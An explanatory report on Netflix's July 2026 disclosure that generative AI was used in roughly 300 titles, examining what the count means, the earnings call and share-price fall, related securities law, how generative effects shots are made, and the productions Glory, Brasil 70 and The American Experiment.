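# Netflix's July 2026 disclosure that generative AI was used in roughly 300 titles

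## What Netflix told shareholders on 16 July 2026

In its second-quarter letter to shareholders on 16 July 2026, the American streaming company Netflix wrote that "GenAI workflows have been used in roughly 300 of our titles" in 2026, and that post-production accounted for more of this work than any other stage (Netflix, 2026). GenAI is short for generative AI, meaning models that produce new images, video, sound or text from prompts or reference material. A title is one film, series or special in the catalogue. Netflix did not define "workflow" or say how much GenAI use was needed for a title to be counted.

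Netflix claimed some use of generative AI in pre-visualization, visual effects and post-production. In pre-visualization, usually called "previs", a crew makes rough moving images to plan shots before filming them. Post-production is the work that follows filming, which consists of editing, visual effects, sound and colour. Visual effects, or VFX, are images that artists create or alter after filming and combine with the footage.

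Reporters worded the number slightly differently. Washenko (2026), in *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year*, kept Netflix's qualifier for the technology site Engadget, while Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, used "around" for the animation trade site Cartoon Brew. The headline of GamesRadar+'s *Netflix admits to using GenAI* omits the qualifier and gives "300 movies and shows". "Over 300" is a misquotation, since "roughly 300" could mean slightly fewer than 300. Netflix used the word "roughly" in both its letter and the interview that followed that day.

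### The passage in the letter

Like other companies listed on American stock exchanges, Netflix reports its results every quarter, which it does in a letter from management to shareholders. The July letter is fourteen pages long, and the last six pages are unaudited financial tables. It is the company's own account of itself, written for current and prospective investors. Netflix attached the usual legal notice about forward-looking statements, which are statements about what it expects to happen, and listed the use of AI in content production among their subjects. The count of titles concerns work already done, but anything Netflix implied about future savings is a forecast, and Netflix warns in the notice that actual results may differ.

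Netflix gave AI a single bullet point in the list of highlights on the first page. It promised a more personal and interactive service for viewers, better tools for advertisers, and series and films of better quality. The list doesn't include the number of titles or mention production speed or cost, which Netflix covered on the fourth page.

Netflix built the body of the letter around three areas of focus: more entertainment value, technology, and monetization (earning more from each member and from advertisers). The passage on film and series production is a single five-sentence paragraph under technology. It sits between two paragraphs on other uses of AI, and the three together take up about half a page. The paragraph before it describes the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help members find something to watch, along with voice search and search in everyday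 language. The paragraph after it covers advertising, where Netflix had extended its AI tools to planning, creative work, campaign management and reporting.

Netflix told shareholders that generative AI had been used in roughly 300 titles. It said use by its "creative partners", its term for the filmmakers, production companies and effects studios that make its titles, was "scaling quickly" at every stage from first concept to final delivery. Netflix said it was increasingly using the tools to get higher quality output, faster and at lower cost than "traditional methods" allow. It added that in some cases productions would have had to leave out key shots and sequences without the technology. Its three examples were *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. According to Netflix, these productions used generative AI for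 highly complex sequences such as larger crowds, historical battles and wide establishing shots of imagined or vanished places.

Apart from the count, Netflix gave no figures for any of this. It did not name a tool, give the cost of a shot or say which of the three productions made which kind of sequence. Netflix wrote in the first sentence that its creative partners use the technology, but in the third that "we" use it to lower costs. A shareholder could not tell from the paragraph whether the savings went to Netflix, the companies it hires, or both.

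### The earnings interview

At 1:45 p.m. Pacific time that day, Netflix streamed on YouTube its earnings interview, a video call in which executives discuss the quarter. The questions come from sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokerages and publish research on companies for investors. The analysts do not appear on the call, so Spencer Wang, the Netflix vice president who runs it, reads their questions aloud, sometimes merging two into one, and a colleague answers. Because nobody outside the company can ask a follow-up, analysts could not press executives on the many claims in their answer about generative AI.

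That answer came in response to the next-to-last question of the session, from Sean Diffley of Morgan Stanley, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript on Netflix's investor site. Diffley asked what Netflix had learned from InterPositive, an AI filmmaking business it had acquired, and how investors should think about savings in making content. He then asked whether any savings would reduce the roughly $20 billion in cash that Netflix spends on programming each year, or go into more programming and better pay for talent.

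Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, replied that it was early days for InterPositive but that generative AI was starting to affect hundreds of productions, and he repeated the figure of roughly 300 titles. He gave figures for one example, 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment*, which he said had taken half the time and half the money of "previous options". He said savings would "likely be reinvested into more content".

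Much of Sarandos's reply followed the letter closely, but the figures for the 17 minutes appear only in the interview. In the letter, Netflix went no further than "lower cost". Netflix also wrote that productions would otherwise have dropped shots "in some cases", while Sarandos said "many of the cases" and gave a lack of money or time as the reason. Diffley had raised better pay for talent as one possible use of the savings, but Sarandos did not mention pay. He also gave no total for what Netflix had saved or expected to save.

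Diffley had reason to ask about the budget. Earlier in the session, Wang had read out a question from Steve Cahall of Wells Fargo, who observed that growth in content amortization was speeding up in 2026. Content amortization is the expense Netflix records as it spreads the cost of a title over the period in which it expects people to watch it. Sarandos answered that Netflix expected content expense to rise by about 10 per cent in 2026, compared with an average of 8 per cent a year over the past five years and 14 per cent over the past decade. He denied any "hyper acceleration". Still, investors watching that expense grow had an obvious interest in a technology that might slow it down, and Sarandos's answer to Diffley gave them little reason to expect lower spending.

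### The quarter's results and the fall in the share price

Generative AI was a minor item in the day's news about Netflix. Revenue for April to June rose 13.4 per cent from a year earlier to $12.56 billion. Operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, rose 11 per cent to $4.19 billion. The operating margin, or operating income as a share of revenue, was 33.4 per cent, slightly better than Netflix had forecast and slightly below the 34.1 per cent of the same quarter in 2025. For the full year, Netflix kept its operating margin target at 31.5 per cent and narrowed its revenue forecast to between $51.0 billion and $51.4 billion.

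Members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, which Netflix reported as growth of 2 per cent, up from 1.5 per cent in 2025. In the interview Greg Peters, the other chief executive, put the increase at 1.5 billion hours, or about 1.6 per cent, so growth was only slightly faster than the year before. Peters argued that hours are a poor guide to value. He expected live events to take 5 per cent of the content budget in 2026 and yield 1 per cent of viewing, but they accounted for six of the ten best days for new sign-ups in five years. Netflix also said in the letter that from 2027 it would publish its detailed viewing report once a year instead of twice.

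Netflix's shares fell within hours. Ortutay's Associated Press report, *Netflix posts higher Q2 results but shares drop due to lukewarm forecast* (2026), put them at $69.02 in after-hours trading, down $5.33, or 7.2 per cent. Roseveare's *Netflix shares tumble after Q3 outlook disappoints* (2026) gave a lower after-hours price of $67.99, down about 8.6 per cent. Both reports start from a close of roughly $74.35 on 16 July, so they probably recorded the price at different times that evening. The stock closed the next day at $68.95, down 7.26 per cent, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 17* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) called that a two-year low.

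Most reports put the forecast first among the reasons for the fall in Netflix's shares. Netflix expected revenue of $12.86 billion for July to September, while analysts, by Ortutay's account, had expected about $13 billion. The forecast implies growth of 11.7 per cent, which Morningstar's *Communications Services Fall as Netflix Outlook Disappoints* noted would be the lowest for any quarter since late 2023. The Desk's *Netflix shares fall after mixed Q2 earnings* (2026) listed two further causes, the shortfall in second-quarter revenue and the cut in viewing reports. The shortfall alone is unlikely to have done much damage, since revenue was only 0.18 per cent below the analysts' average in S&P Global Market Intelligence's figures. Investors may have worried more about weak advertising revenue, which Ansari and Savla (2026), in *Netflix postQ*, put at $618 million, 7.2 per cent below expectations.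 Netflix calls advertising a top priority.

Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* gave the most weight to the viewing reports. That reading fits the stock's longer decline, by then about a third since April, which Fortune (2026) linked to worries about slowing engagement as well as the outlook. Publishing less about viewing while investors are worried about it invites suspicion, whatever the company's reasons. Netflix said it wanted to focus attention on revenue and operating profit, and that hours alone don't measure the quality and variety of what people watch.

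The market as a whole also fell on 17 July, and much of that day's coverage discussed AI for reasons unrelated to film production. *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping* (Choe, 2026) described investors selling chipmakers and other winners of the AI boom, partly because they doubted AI would produce the hoped-for profits and partly because of a new low-cost Chinese model. The S&P 500 lost 1 per cent that day and Disney's shares about 2 per cent, so the general decline explains only a small part of the fall in Netflix's shares. Reports attributed the rest to the company's forecast, advertising and viewing. Ortutay's report on the results mentioned AI in a sentence about search and recommendations but left out the 300 titles.

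## What the figure of roughly 300 titles counts

The phrases "GenAI workflows", "used in", "our titles" and "in 2026" in Netflix's sentence about generative AI can each be read narrowly or broadly. In a footnote to the same letter, Netflix defined a "view" as the hours members watched divided by the title's running time, and gave the period over which it adds up views. It included no such footnote for the GenAI sentence and no list of the roughly 300 titles. Outsiders have to work out what the number means from Netflix's other statements, especially its rules for the companies that make its programmes.

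### The four terms

Netflix had published its rules for using generative AI in production by August 2025, and TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes them at length. In them, Netflix describes GenAI tools as letting users rapidly generate new and "creatively unique" video, sound, text and images, and defines a "custom GenAI workflow" as "a pipeline built from multiple tools or models". If "workflow" had the same meaning in the July 2026 disclosure, a production would have been counted only if it combined multiple tools or models, and typing one prompt into an image generator would not have been enough.

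That is probably too strict. The word "custom" seems to narrow that phrase, and elsewhere in the rules "creative workflow" just means the way a crew gets a job done. According to a machine-made transcript, *$NFLX Netflix Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Sarandos listed set references, previs, visual effects, sequence preparation and shot planning as current uses in the July interview. A reference picture for a set takes one tool and perhaps a few minutes. "GenAI workflow" more likely means any production process in which someone used a generative tool at some step.

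"Used in" could mean that generated material appears in the finished film, or only that someone working on the film used a generative tool. The second meaning fits better, because Netflix said the tools were used at every stage from concept to delivery, and crews don't make planning images for the screen. The remark that post-production has "the largest concentration of work" suggests that a good deal of generated material ends up in finished programmes. But a few effects-heavy series could account for most of that work, while many of the other titles used the tools only for planning.

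Netflix may be able to separate titles with AI-generated material in the finished programme from those that used generative AI only in other ways. It asks partners to report any intended use of generative AI to their contact at the company. Low-risk uses are unlikely to need legal review, but partners need written approval if the output includes final deliverables (the material that makes up the finished programme), a performer's likeness, personal data or other people's intellectual property. If partners follow these rules, Netflix should have the records to separate the two groups. It did not say how many titles contain generated material in their final form, which would be more informative than the figure of roughly 300, or whether it compiled that figure from partners' reports.

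"Our titles" most likely means what Netflix calls originals, although the phrase could cover everything on the service, including films and series licensed from other studios. Netflix attributed the work to its creative partners, Sarandos spoke of "hundreds of our productions", and the reporting rules apply to people producing content for Netflix. The company would also have little way of knowing which tools another studio had used on a film before Netflix licensed it. Which titles count as originals varies by country. *Netflix Now Has Over 4,000 Netflix Originals*, an article on the independent catalogue-tracking site What's on Netflix, points out that the BBC series *Bodyguard* is an original in the United States, while *Better Call Saul* carries the label in the United Kingdom.

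Lang took "in 2026" to mean the first half of the year, which must be about right, since Netflix published the figure on 16 July. It is unclear whether the 300 titles were released in those months or only worked on then. Netflix gave 2026 as the year the tools were used and did not mention release dates, so the count could include a series due in 2027. Sarandos left out the year, saying that GenAI workflows "now have been used" in roughly 300 titles. Taken alone, that could mean a running total going back several years, but he was following the letter closely at that point, so he was probably just shortening it.

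The best-supported reading is that someone used a generative AI tool at some step of production, between January and mid-July 2026, on about 300 films, series and specials that Netflix commissioned. Each part of that reading is an inference that Netflix could confirm or correct with a short clarification.

### Hard cases

Under this reading, a title counts even if generative AI was used only for concept art that never reaches the screen, or for one background in a single shot. Cartoon Brew reported that Netflix's rules treat mood boards and concept sketches as low-risk uses of GenAI, which would still count. Netflix has used AI more heavily than this before. In January 2023, its Japanese office announced that AI software had generated background images for the animated short *Dog and Boy*, and cited a labour shortage in the anime industry. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*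 (Gerut, 2026) describes *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary with 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. Under this reading it counts as one title, as would a production that used AI for a single sketch.

It is less clear whether the count includes dubbing and subtitles. A machine-translated subtitle is new text and a synthetic voice is new sound, so both fit Netflix's description of GenAI. Its rules also call for caution with visual ADR, in which an editor alters an actor's lips or face to match new dialogue. But Netflix gave the count in a passage about making films and series, and companies usually treat translation as separate work on a finished programme. The size of the count is weak evidence that it leaves translation out, because Netflix subtitles so much of its catalogue that regular use of AI for subtitles would probably have pushed the count well past 300.

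A licensed title probably doesn't count, for the reasons already given, but Netflix sometimes takes over production of a licensed series. Sarandos told analysts that the Mexican series *Rosario Tijeras* began as a licensed show from TV Azteca and that Netflix took over production from the fourth season. AI work on the series would presumably count only from that season on. A title still in production probably does count, because Netflix's time frame refers to when AI was used, not when the title was released, and its figure includes work at the concept stage.

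Netflix seems to count each season of a series as a separate title. The footnote on views gives a formula "for each title", and Netflix applies it in the letter to the fifth season of *Rosario Tijeras* alone. *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026), the viewing report Netflix published the same day, lists 100 million views for *Bridgerton* season 4 alone. The research firm Ampere Analysis also counts television by season, in figures that Cineuropa reported. What's on Netflix, however, counts all the seasons of *Grace and Frankie* as one title in its tally of originals. The choice matters less for a figure covering half a year than it would for the whole catalogue, since few series have more than one season in progress at once.

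### Titles that used AI and titles made by AI

GamesRadar+ told its readers that they had probably watched "content created with AI" if they had used Netflix in 2026. The phrase is defensible, but it suggests much more extensive use of AI than Netflix described. Netflix did not say that any of the roughly 300 titles was AI-generated, in the sense that a model produced most of its pictures and sound. The three it named are live-action productions, as Lang noted, in which the tools made particular sequences. Most of the others could be ordinary productions with a few generated elements, or with none that viewers see.

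The generative AI in this count is also distinct from older uses of machine learning, the broader set of techniques in which software learns patterns from data. Netflix has long used machine learning to predict what a member will want to watch, and effects artists use it to trace the outline of an actor or clean up a grainy image. These tools sort, measure or repair existing material, while Netflix's description of GenAI covers only tools that make something new. Nothing in the July letter suggests that Netflix's AI search and recommendations count toward the 300.

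Image repair can be hard to classify. A program that sharpens an old photograph may fill in detail the camera never recorded, which one person would call restoration and another generation. Sarandos's phrase for the 17 minutes, "AI-enhanced footage", could cover either. If Netflix counted every production that used a modern clean-up tool, 300 would be an unremarkable number.

### Why the count doesn't measure the amount of AI

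A count of titles doesn't measure how much AI-generated footage each one contains. If one streaming company used a single four-second AI-generated shot in each of 300 titles, and another used ten minutes of generated footage in each of 300, both could truthfully tell shareholders that they used generative AI in 300 titles.

The first company has put 20 minutes of generated footage on screen and the second has put 50 hours, which is 150 times as much. Generated footage makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the first company's output and 10 per cent of the second's. The effects on cost, jobs and what viewers see would be very different, but a reader couldn't tell the two companies apart from the count. The 17 minutes in *The American Experiment* alone come close to the first company's total for the year.

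A count of titles measures how widely a tool has spread, and a technique used on roughly 300 productions is past the stage of isolated trials. To show how much crews use it, Netflix would have to report a measure such as minutes of finished footage, the share of effects shots involving a generative tool, or money spent. For example, Sarandos said that *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science-fiction series from 2025, used a text-to-video generator for a scene in which a building collapses. One effects company, Control, delivered around 200 shots for the series, according to Creative Bloq's *Netflix's new AI rules are a bit hypocritical*. The series would count as one title whether generative AI was used in one of those shots or all of them.

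The same weakness affects comparisons over time. If all 300 productions went from a single generated sketch to ten minutes of generated footage, the count would stay at 300. It could also double while the amount of generated footage fell. Once nearly every crew uses some generative tool at some step, the count will mostly depend on how many titles Netflix makes, much as a count of films edited on a computer would today mostly depend on how many films are made.

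Lang called the disclosure a significant jump from the handful of examples Netflix had discussed before. Use has surely grown, but the 300 titles can't be compared directly with those examples, which were productions Netflix chose to talk about. *The Eternaut*, for instance, drew attention because generated video appeared in the finished series for the first time. Tubefilter's *Netflix is going whole hog on gen AI* (2025) reported that Netflix had already used generative AI to visualize scenes and plan shots. If the 300 includes planning work, the comparable figure for 2025 was more than a handful, though nobody outside Netflix knows what it was.

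### What share of Netflix's output 300 represents

Netflix gave no total for comparison, so the share that the 300 titles represent ranges from under 2 per cent to more than three quarters, depending on the total used. What's on Netflix's *What's New on Netflix Stats* tracks everything added to the American service. In late 2026 it listed 2,517 additions for the year, including 655 originals. It gave an average of 53.6 additions a week, so the figures cover about 47 weeks, roughly to the end of November. Originals therefore arrived at about 14 a week. If the pace was steady, about 390 would have come out in the 28 weeks to 16 July.

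Three of the other totals come from different counts. *Netflix Library by the Numbers 2024*, from the same site, What's on Netflix, reported 589 new originals for 2024 and a library of more than 7,000 titles at the end of that year. Netflix's first viewing report, *What We Watched*, covered more than 18,000 original and licensed titles for January to June 2023, leaving out anything watched for less than 50,000 hours.

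| Total to compare with | Number | 300 as a share | Main problem with the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals added in the US, 1 January to 16 July 2026 | about 390 (estimate) | 77% | Leaves out titles still in production |
| Originals added in the US, 2026 to late November | 655 | 46% | Covers four more months than the count |
| Originals added in the US, all of 2025 | about 680 | 44% | A different year |
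| New originals, 2024 | 589 | 51% | A different year, counted another way |
| All titles added in the US, 2026 to late November | 2,517 | 12% | Mostly licensed titles |
| Netflix original films and series to date | about 3,900 | 8% | Mostly older than the tools |
| Titles in the library, end of 2024 | over 7,000 | about 4% | Includes licensed and older titles |
| Titles in the first viewing report, 2023 | over 18,000 | under 2% | Includes licensed and older titles |

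The last four rows are poor comparisons because their totals include titles that could never have been in the count. Crews finished most of the programmes in Netflix's library before these tools existed, and other studios made many of them. A share of 2 or 4 per cent therefore doesn't show that Netflix barely uses generative AI.

Recent originals are a fairer basis, but the share depends on what "in 2026" means. If the 300 titles had all been released by mid-July, Netflix used generative AI in about three quarters of the 390 originals it had released by then. If they include titles in production, the total has to include those as well, and Netflix doesn't publish that number. As an illustration, if Netflix had another year's worth of originals in production, about 725 at the 2026 pace, the total would be about 1,115 and the share 27 per cent.

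Smaller mismatches add to the uncertainty. The site's figures cover the American service, while Netflix makes programmes in more than 50 countries and labels originals differently from place to place. The site's two figures for 2024 also disagree. Its statistics page gives 2,088 additions that year, 32 per cent of them originals, which comes to about 670, or about 80 more than the 589 in its annual review. One possible reason is that the statistics page tracks new seasons as well as new series. Netflix's figure is also approximate. If the company rounded to the nearest hundred, the true count could be from 250 to just under 350, which is between 64 and 90 per cent of the estimated 390. "About half of a year's originals" conveys the size of the number reasonably well, but it isn't a measured rate of adoption.

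### The legal standing of the figure

The count is a statement about the past, so American law treats it differently from a forecast. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they label them as forecasts and warn investors about the risks. Netflix's notice on forward-looking statements serves that purpose. The protection doesn't cover statements of present or historical fact. Netflix could rely on the notice if expected savings failed to appear, but not if the count was wrong when Netflix published it.

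No outside accountant has verified the number, and even a year-end audit wouldn't normally cover it, because a count of titles by production method isn't an accounting figure. Investors are relying on Netflix's own records and its unstated definition of what counts.

Netflix's disclosures are subject to Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, which forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A loosely worded count would be hard to prove false. It would also be hard to show that the figure of roughly 300 titles mattered much to investors. Entertainment sites covered it, but reports on the fall in the share price attributed the fall to the forecast, advertising and viewing.

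The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule, has acted against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, often called "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay a combined $400,000. The SEC found that Delphia had advertised using AI and clients' data in its investment decisions when it had no such capability. In January 2025 it settled, without a fine, with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had claimed its drive-through ordering system removed the need for staff to take orders. Human workers were still handling most of the orders. In both cases the SEC objected to claims about what a product could do, whereas the doubts about Netflix's figure concern how much use of AI it takes for a title to count.

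## How the tools work and what they made in the productions Netflix named

Netflix reported that GenAI work was most concentrated in post-production, where effects artists work shot by shot. A shot is the continuous footage between two cuts. A generative model can produce part of a shot, such as a crowd or a skyline, but artists still have to prepare the material that guides the model, choose among the results and fit the chosen one to the filmed footage.

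An invented example illustrates the usual method. In a football drama set in 1970, a player walks out of the tunnel and looks up at a full stadium. The crew filmed the actor in a real stadium with 60 extras and thousands of empty seats. The shot lasts four seconds at 24 frames a second, so the artists have to fill the stands in 96 separate images.

### From filmed footage to a finished shot

Artists start with the filmed footage, called the plate. They track it, calculating from the frames how the camera moved, and then separate the actor from the background. If he was filmed in front of a green screen, software can remove the green (keying). Otherwise, someone has to trace his outline through the shot (rotoscoping). The artists also collect reference images, such as photographs of football crowds from 1970 and a still of how the finished stands should look.

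Older methods need nearly all of this too. A compositor named Whiteson describes how to fill a stadium with people in an article on the website of Unreal Engine, software for building games and virtual film sets. The steps are tracking, keying or rotoscoping, copying pieces of the shot and blending in atmosphere. Whiteson calls the work tedious and gets perhaps four or five such requests a year. The article promotes a different way of making crowds, so its publisher had a reason to emphasize how tedious the work is. A generative model mainly replaces the copying and leaves the other steps in place, although machine learning has made rotoscoping faster.

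Next the artist conditions the model, which means giving it inputs that narrow what it can produce. Most video generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers gradually add random noise to clean pictures. At stage *t* the noisy picture is *x*(*t*) = *a*(*t*)·*x*(0) + *b*(*t*)·ε, where *x*(0) is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and *a* and *b* set the amount of each. At first *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, and by the last stage the picture is almost all noise. The model learns to estimate ε from the noisy picture. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, often over a few dozen steps. A video model processes the frames of a clip together, so its estimate for one frame depends on the others.

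A written prompt such as "A packed football stadium in 1970" fits countless pictures, most of them with the wrong number of tiers or the camera in the wrong place. For an effects shot, the artist can narrow the possibilities by adding the plate, a mask marking the seats to fill, a depth map recording how far each surface is from the camera, and the reference still. A common technique, classifier-free guidance, controls how closely the output follows the prompt. The model estimates the noise with and without the prompt, and the software combines the two estimates as ε(without) + *w* × [ε(with) − ε(without)]. A weight *w* of 1 gives the ordinary prompted estimate. Higher weights push the picture closer to the prompt, though very high ones tend to give harsh colours and less variety.

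Generators are still hard to control precisely. An artist who builds a crowd from three-dimensional figures can move one spectator three seats to the left without changing anyone else. With a generator, a small change to the prompt may replace people throughout the stand. The artist can mask a small area and regenerate only that part, but the new patch has to match its surroundings in all 96 frames.

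The artist generates several candidates, each from different random noise, so the same inputs give a different crowd every time. In older methods, a supervisor approves a rough version and artists refine it, knowing fairly well what the next version will look like. A generator immediately produces something that looks finished, and more of the work is sorting good results from bad ones.

Some errors appear only in motion. A spectator's scarf may change colour, two faces may merge, or a man briefly hidden behind the actor may reappear as someone else. Video models make fewer of these mistakes than image models applied to one frame at a time. But a distant face may be only a few pixels wide, which leaves little detail to carry from one frame to the next.

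Consistency from one shot to another is harder. If the next shot looks back from the halfway line, the stand needs the same banners and roof, but two separately generated clips are not views of the same stadium. Artists who build the stadium as a three-dimensional model can point a virtual camera at it from any side. One solution is to combine the methods, using a simple three-dimensional model for the layout and a generator for the surface detail.

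The compositor then joins the chosen clip to the plate. The basic formula for each pixel's colour is *C* = α*F* + (1 − α)*B*, where *F* is the colour of the foreground (the actor), *B* is the colour of the background (the generated crowd) and α is the actor's share. Where the actor fully covers the pixel, α is 1. At the edge of his hair it might be 0.4, so the pixel takes 40 per cent of its colour from the actor and the rest from the crowd. This method also lets the compositor lay the original actor back over a generated picture, which keeps the performance as the camera recorded it even if the model has redrawn him.

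A conventional computer-generated crowd usually comes with shadows, reflections and depth in separate files, so the compositor can darken the shadows without changing anything else. An AI-generated clip usually comes as a single flat layer. The compositor also has to match its grain, blur and lens distortion to the camera footage, because a crowd sharper than the actor in front of it looks pasted in.

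Generated footage can also fall short in resolution and colour. A 4K television frame has about 8.3 million pixels (3,840 by 2,160). A generator working at 1,920 by 1,080 produces a quarter as many, and upscaling software has to fill in the rest, which can make fine textures shimmer. Ordinary video files with eight bits per colour channel record 256 levels of brightness. Ten-bit files record 1,024, and professional cameras often record more. When a colourist brightens a dark sky in an eight-bit file, what should be a smooth gradient may show visible bands.

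Artists then correct any remaining errors. They might paint out a sixth finger, regenerate one corner of the stand, or use older methods to fill a patch the tool can't get right. The effects supervisor and the director review the shot as they would any other, and Netflix's rules require a further written approval if the finished programme includes generated material.

*Turn an empty stadium into a packed crowd with AI VFX*, a tutorial from Beeble, which sells AI effects software, shows the combined approach on nearly the same task. It fills an empty stadium using generative AI, compositing and a Beeble tool called SwitchX, with practice footage from another company, ActionVFX. The tutorial is decent evidence that one good-looking shot is possible, but much weaker evidence that the approach would work for a series, where a director may ask for changes and the crowd has to match from shot to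 shot.

### Crowds, battles and establishing shots

The three kinds of sequence Netflix named in July vary considerably in difficulty. "Enhanced crowds" presumably means adding people to a filmed group, as in the stadium example. Before generative AI, a production could hire more extras, or film the same extras in different blocks of seats and combine the takes. It could also add digital figures or people filmed separately.

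The Indian effects studio FutureWorks used separately filmed people for a Netflix football production shot between March and September 2021. For the more complex shots, with the camera moving during a match, it filmed individual fans against a green screen and made 200 layers from them, matching the direction of the sunlight and the position of the camera. Artists put each person on a flat digital card, placed the cards in the seats one at a time, and relit them to match the light at the stadium. According to the studio, the technique suited wide-angle camera moves and fast cutting. Flat cards would look less convincing if the camera lingered or moved around them. Changing weather also caused problems throughout the seven-month production.

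A generative model could replace much of the green-screen shoot and the work of placing people seat by seat. The generated crowd would still have to match the light in the footage and react to the game as football supporters do. They rise when a striker breaks through and sit down when he misses, and supporters at only one end of the ground celebrate. A crowd that moves convincingly but at the wrong moment is useless for that shot, and this timing is hard to specify in a prompt.

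Historical battles are the most demanding of the three because the figures touch and affect one another. Productions traditionally use re-enactors, stunt performers, horses and controlled explosions, and may add digital soldiers that move by programmed rules. Generated video tends to go wrong where bodies and objects meet. A bayonet may bend into an arm, or a soldier may fall before the musket fires. Smoke, distance and quick cutting hide many of these faults, so a three-second wide shot is far easier to generate than hand-to-hand fighting.

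Documentaries suit the technology partly because their shots don't always have to match. A drama has to follow the same characters through a battle, with the same wounds and on the same ground. In a documentary, a shot of soldiers crossing a field may only need to illustrate a historian's sentence before the film returns to the interview, and the next shot can show a different part of the field.

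An establishing shot shows viewers where a scene takes place. Film studios once had artists paint vanished or imagined places on glass. Artists now combine photographs with digital painting and project the result onto simple three-dimensional shapes so that the camera can move slightly. With generative AI, an artist can make the still picture from references, then use a video model to add moving water, chimney smoke or people in the distance.

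These are probably the easiest shots to generate, since they are short, the camera moves slowly and no actor needs to be recognizable. The greater risk is that a picture looks right but is factually wrong. A model trained largely on modern photographs could easily put the current steeple of Independence Hall in Philadelphia, which dates from 1828, in a scene set in 1776, and few viewers would notice. Matte painters could make the same mistake, but they have to find out what the building looked like before drawing it, whereas a generator fills any gap in the references with no warning.

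### *Glory*, *Brasil 70* and *The American Experiment*

Netflix did not say which of the three productions contained which of the three kinds of sequence. The historical battles are almost certainly from *The American Experiment*, which covers the American Revolution, since *Glory* is about boxing and *Brasil 70* is about football. The crowd scenes could come from all three.

*Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, known in English as *Brazil 70: The Third Star*, has the best-documented effects. Netflix's *'Brazil '70* (2026), an announcement published two days before the 29 May premiere, describes a miniseries about Brazil's 1970 World Cup victory, made with the Brazilian company O2 Filmes and filmed in Brazil and Mexico. The series is a drama, with Lucas Agrícola as Pelé, although POV Magazine's *What Place Does Artificial Intelligence Have in Documentaries?* (2026) groups it with *The American Experiment*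 as a documentary series. The distinction matters when a crowd is invented, because viewers don't expect the stands in a drama to be a record of the day.

*Brazil 70* (Frei, 2026), published on the trade site The Art of VFX, lists five effects companies that worked on the series: Picma Creative Post, FOLKS, o2poste, NetFX and Eyeline. It lists Craig Wentworth as the production's overall effects supervisor. NetFX is Netflix's own effects network, and Eyeline is the company Sarandos mentioned to analysts.

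Eyeline built large stadium environments and created and animated digital crowds, according to Frei's *Eyeline Studios Reveals the Invisible VFX Behind Netflix's Brazil 70* (2026), which summarizes a promotional film about the work. Failes shared the film in *Go behind the scenes of 'Brazil 70' with EYELINE* (2026) on 9 June, five weeks before the letter to shareholders. Frei's *Brazil* (2026) credits Picma, which is based in São Paulo, with historic stadiums, digital crowds and period settings across hundreds of shots.

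Frei does not mention generative AI in either summary. "Digital crowd" could mean three-dimensional figures, filmed people on cards, generated video or a mixture. Netflix named the series and enhanced crowds in the same sentence, so a generative tool very likely produced some of the spectators. Eyeline is the obvious candidate because Sarandos counted it among Netflix's generative AI resources, but that is an inference. The evidence does not show which matches in the series have AI-generated crowds, or how many, if any, of the hundreds of shots Frei credits to Picma used AI.

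Effects companies could already recreate Brazilian sporting history without generative AI. VFX Voice's *Senna Fast Tracks Brazil on the Global VFX Circuit* reports that the Brazilian studio Miagui helped recreate Ayrton Senna's Monaco Grand Prix races with computer-generated imagery for *Senna*, Netflix's miniseries about the racing driver. Where productions would otherwise have dropped key shots, the obstacle was therefore probably money or time, as Sarandos said, rather than technical limits.

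Much less is public about *Glory*. Netflix's *Revenge, Rage and Redemption* describes it as a thriller set in the boxing world of Haryana, in northern India, that begins with the mysterious death of a young Olympic hopeful. Gibson's *Everything You Need to Know About 'Glory'* says filming took place in Punjab and finished in mid-May 2025. Netflix released the series on 1 May 2026, which left nearly a year for post-production. Enhanced crowds might appear around a boxing ring or in an establishing shot of an arena, but these are guesses. Netflix does not appear to have identified the shots, the company that made them or the tools used.

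*The American Experiment* is the only one of the three productions with a published amount of AI footage. Netflix released the documentary series on 24 June 2026 for the 250th anniversary of American independence. Brian Knappenberger directed it, and the executive producers include Tom Hanks, according to Netflix's *Oh Say Can You Stream* (2026). *The American Experiment on Netflix*, a page on Netflix's promotional site Tudum, credits Luminant and Playtone with producing the series, but they may have hired others to make the AI footage.

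The 17 minutes that Sarandos cited average 3.4 minutes for each of the five episodes. That would be about 255 shots at four seconds each, or about 128 at eight seconds, and either would be a substantial effects job. By comparison, one company delivered roughly 200 shots for *The Eternaut*, most or all of which may have used conventional effects. So in this case at least, "used in" means much more than a sketch or a single background.

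The content of the 17 minutes is less certain. PhillyVoice's *Philly stars in Netflix's 'The American Experiment'* (2026) notes that the series contains re-enactments of events in the Revolutionary War, so the crew had footage of actors to build on. A model may have added soldiers or buildings around a small group of performers, which would fit Sarandos's phrase "AI-enhanced footage". Other shots may contain no camera footage at all.

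Two published stills suggest the kinds of image involved. TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* (2026) shows the actor David D'Amico as George Washington on a balcony above a crowded street. POV Magazine shows a computer-generated fleet of tall ships under a cloudy sky. The first looks like a typical enhanced crowd and the second like a typical establishing shot, but neither caption credits a generative tool, and conventional effects could have produced both.

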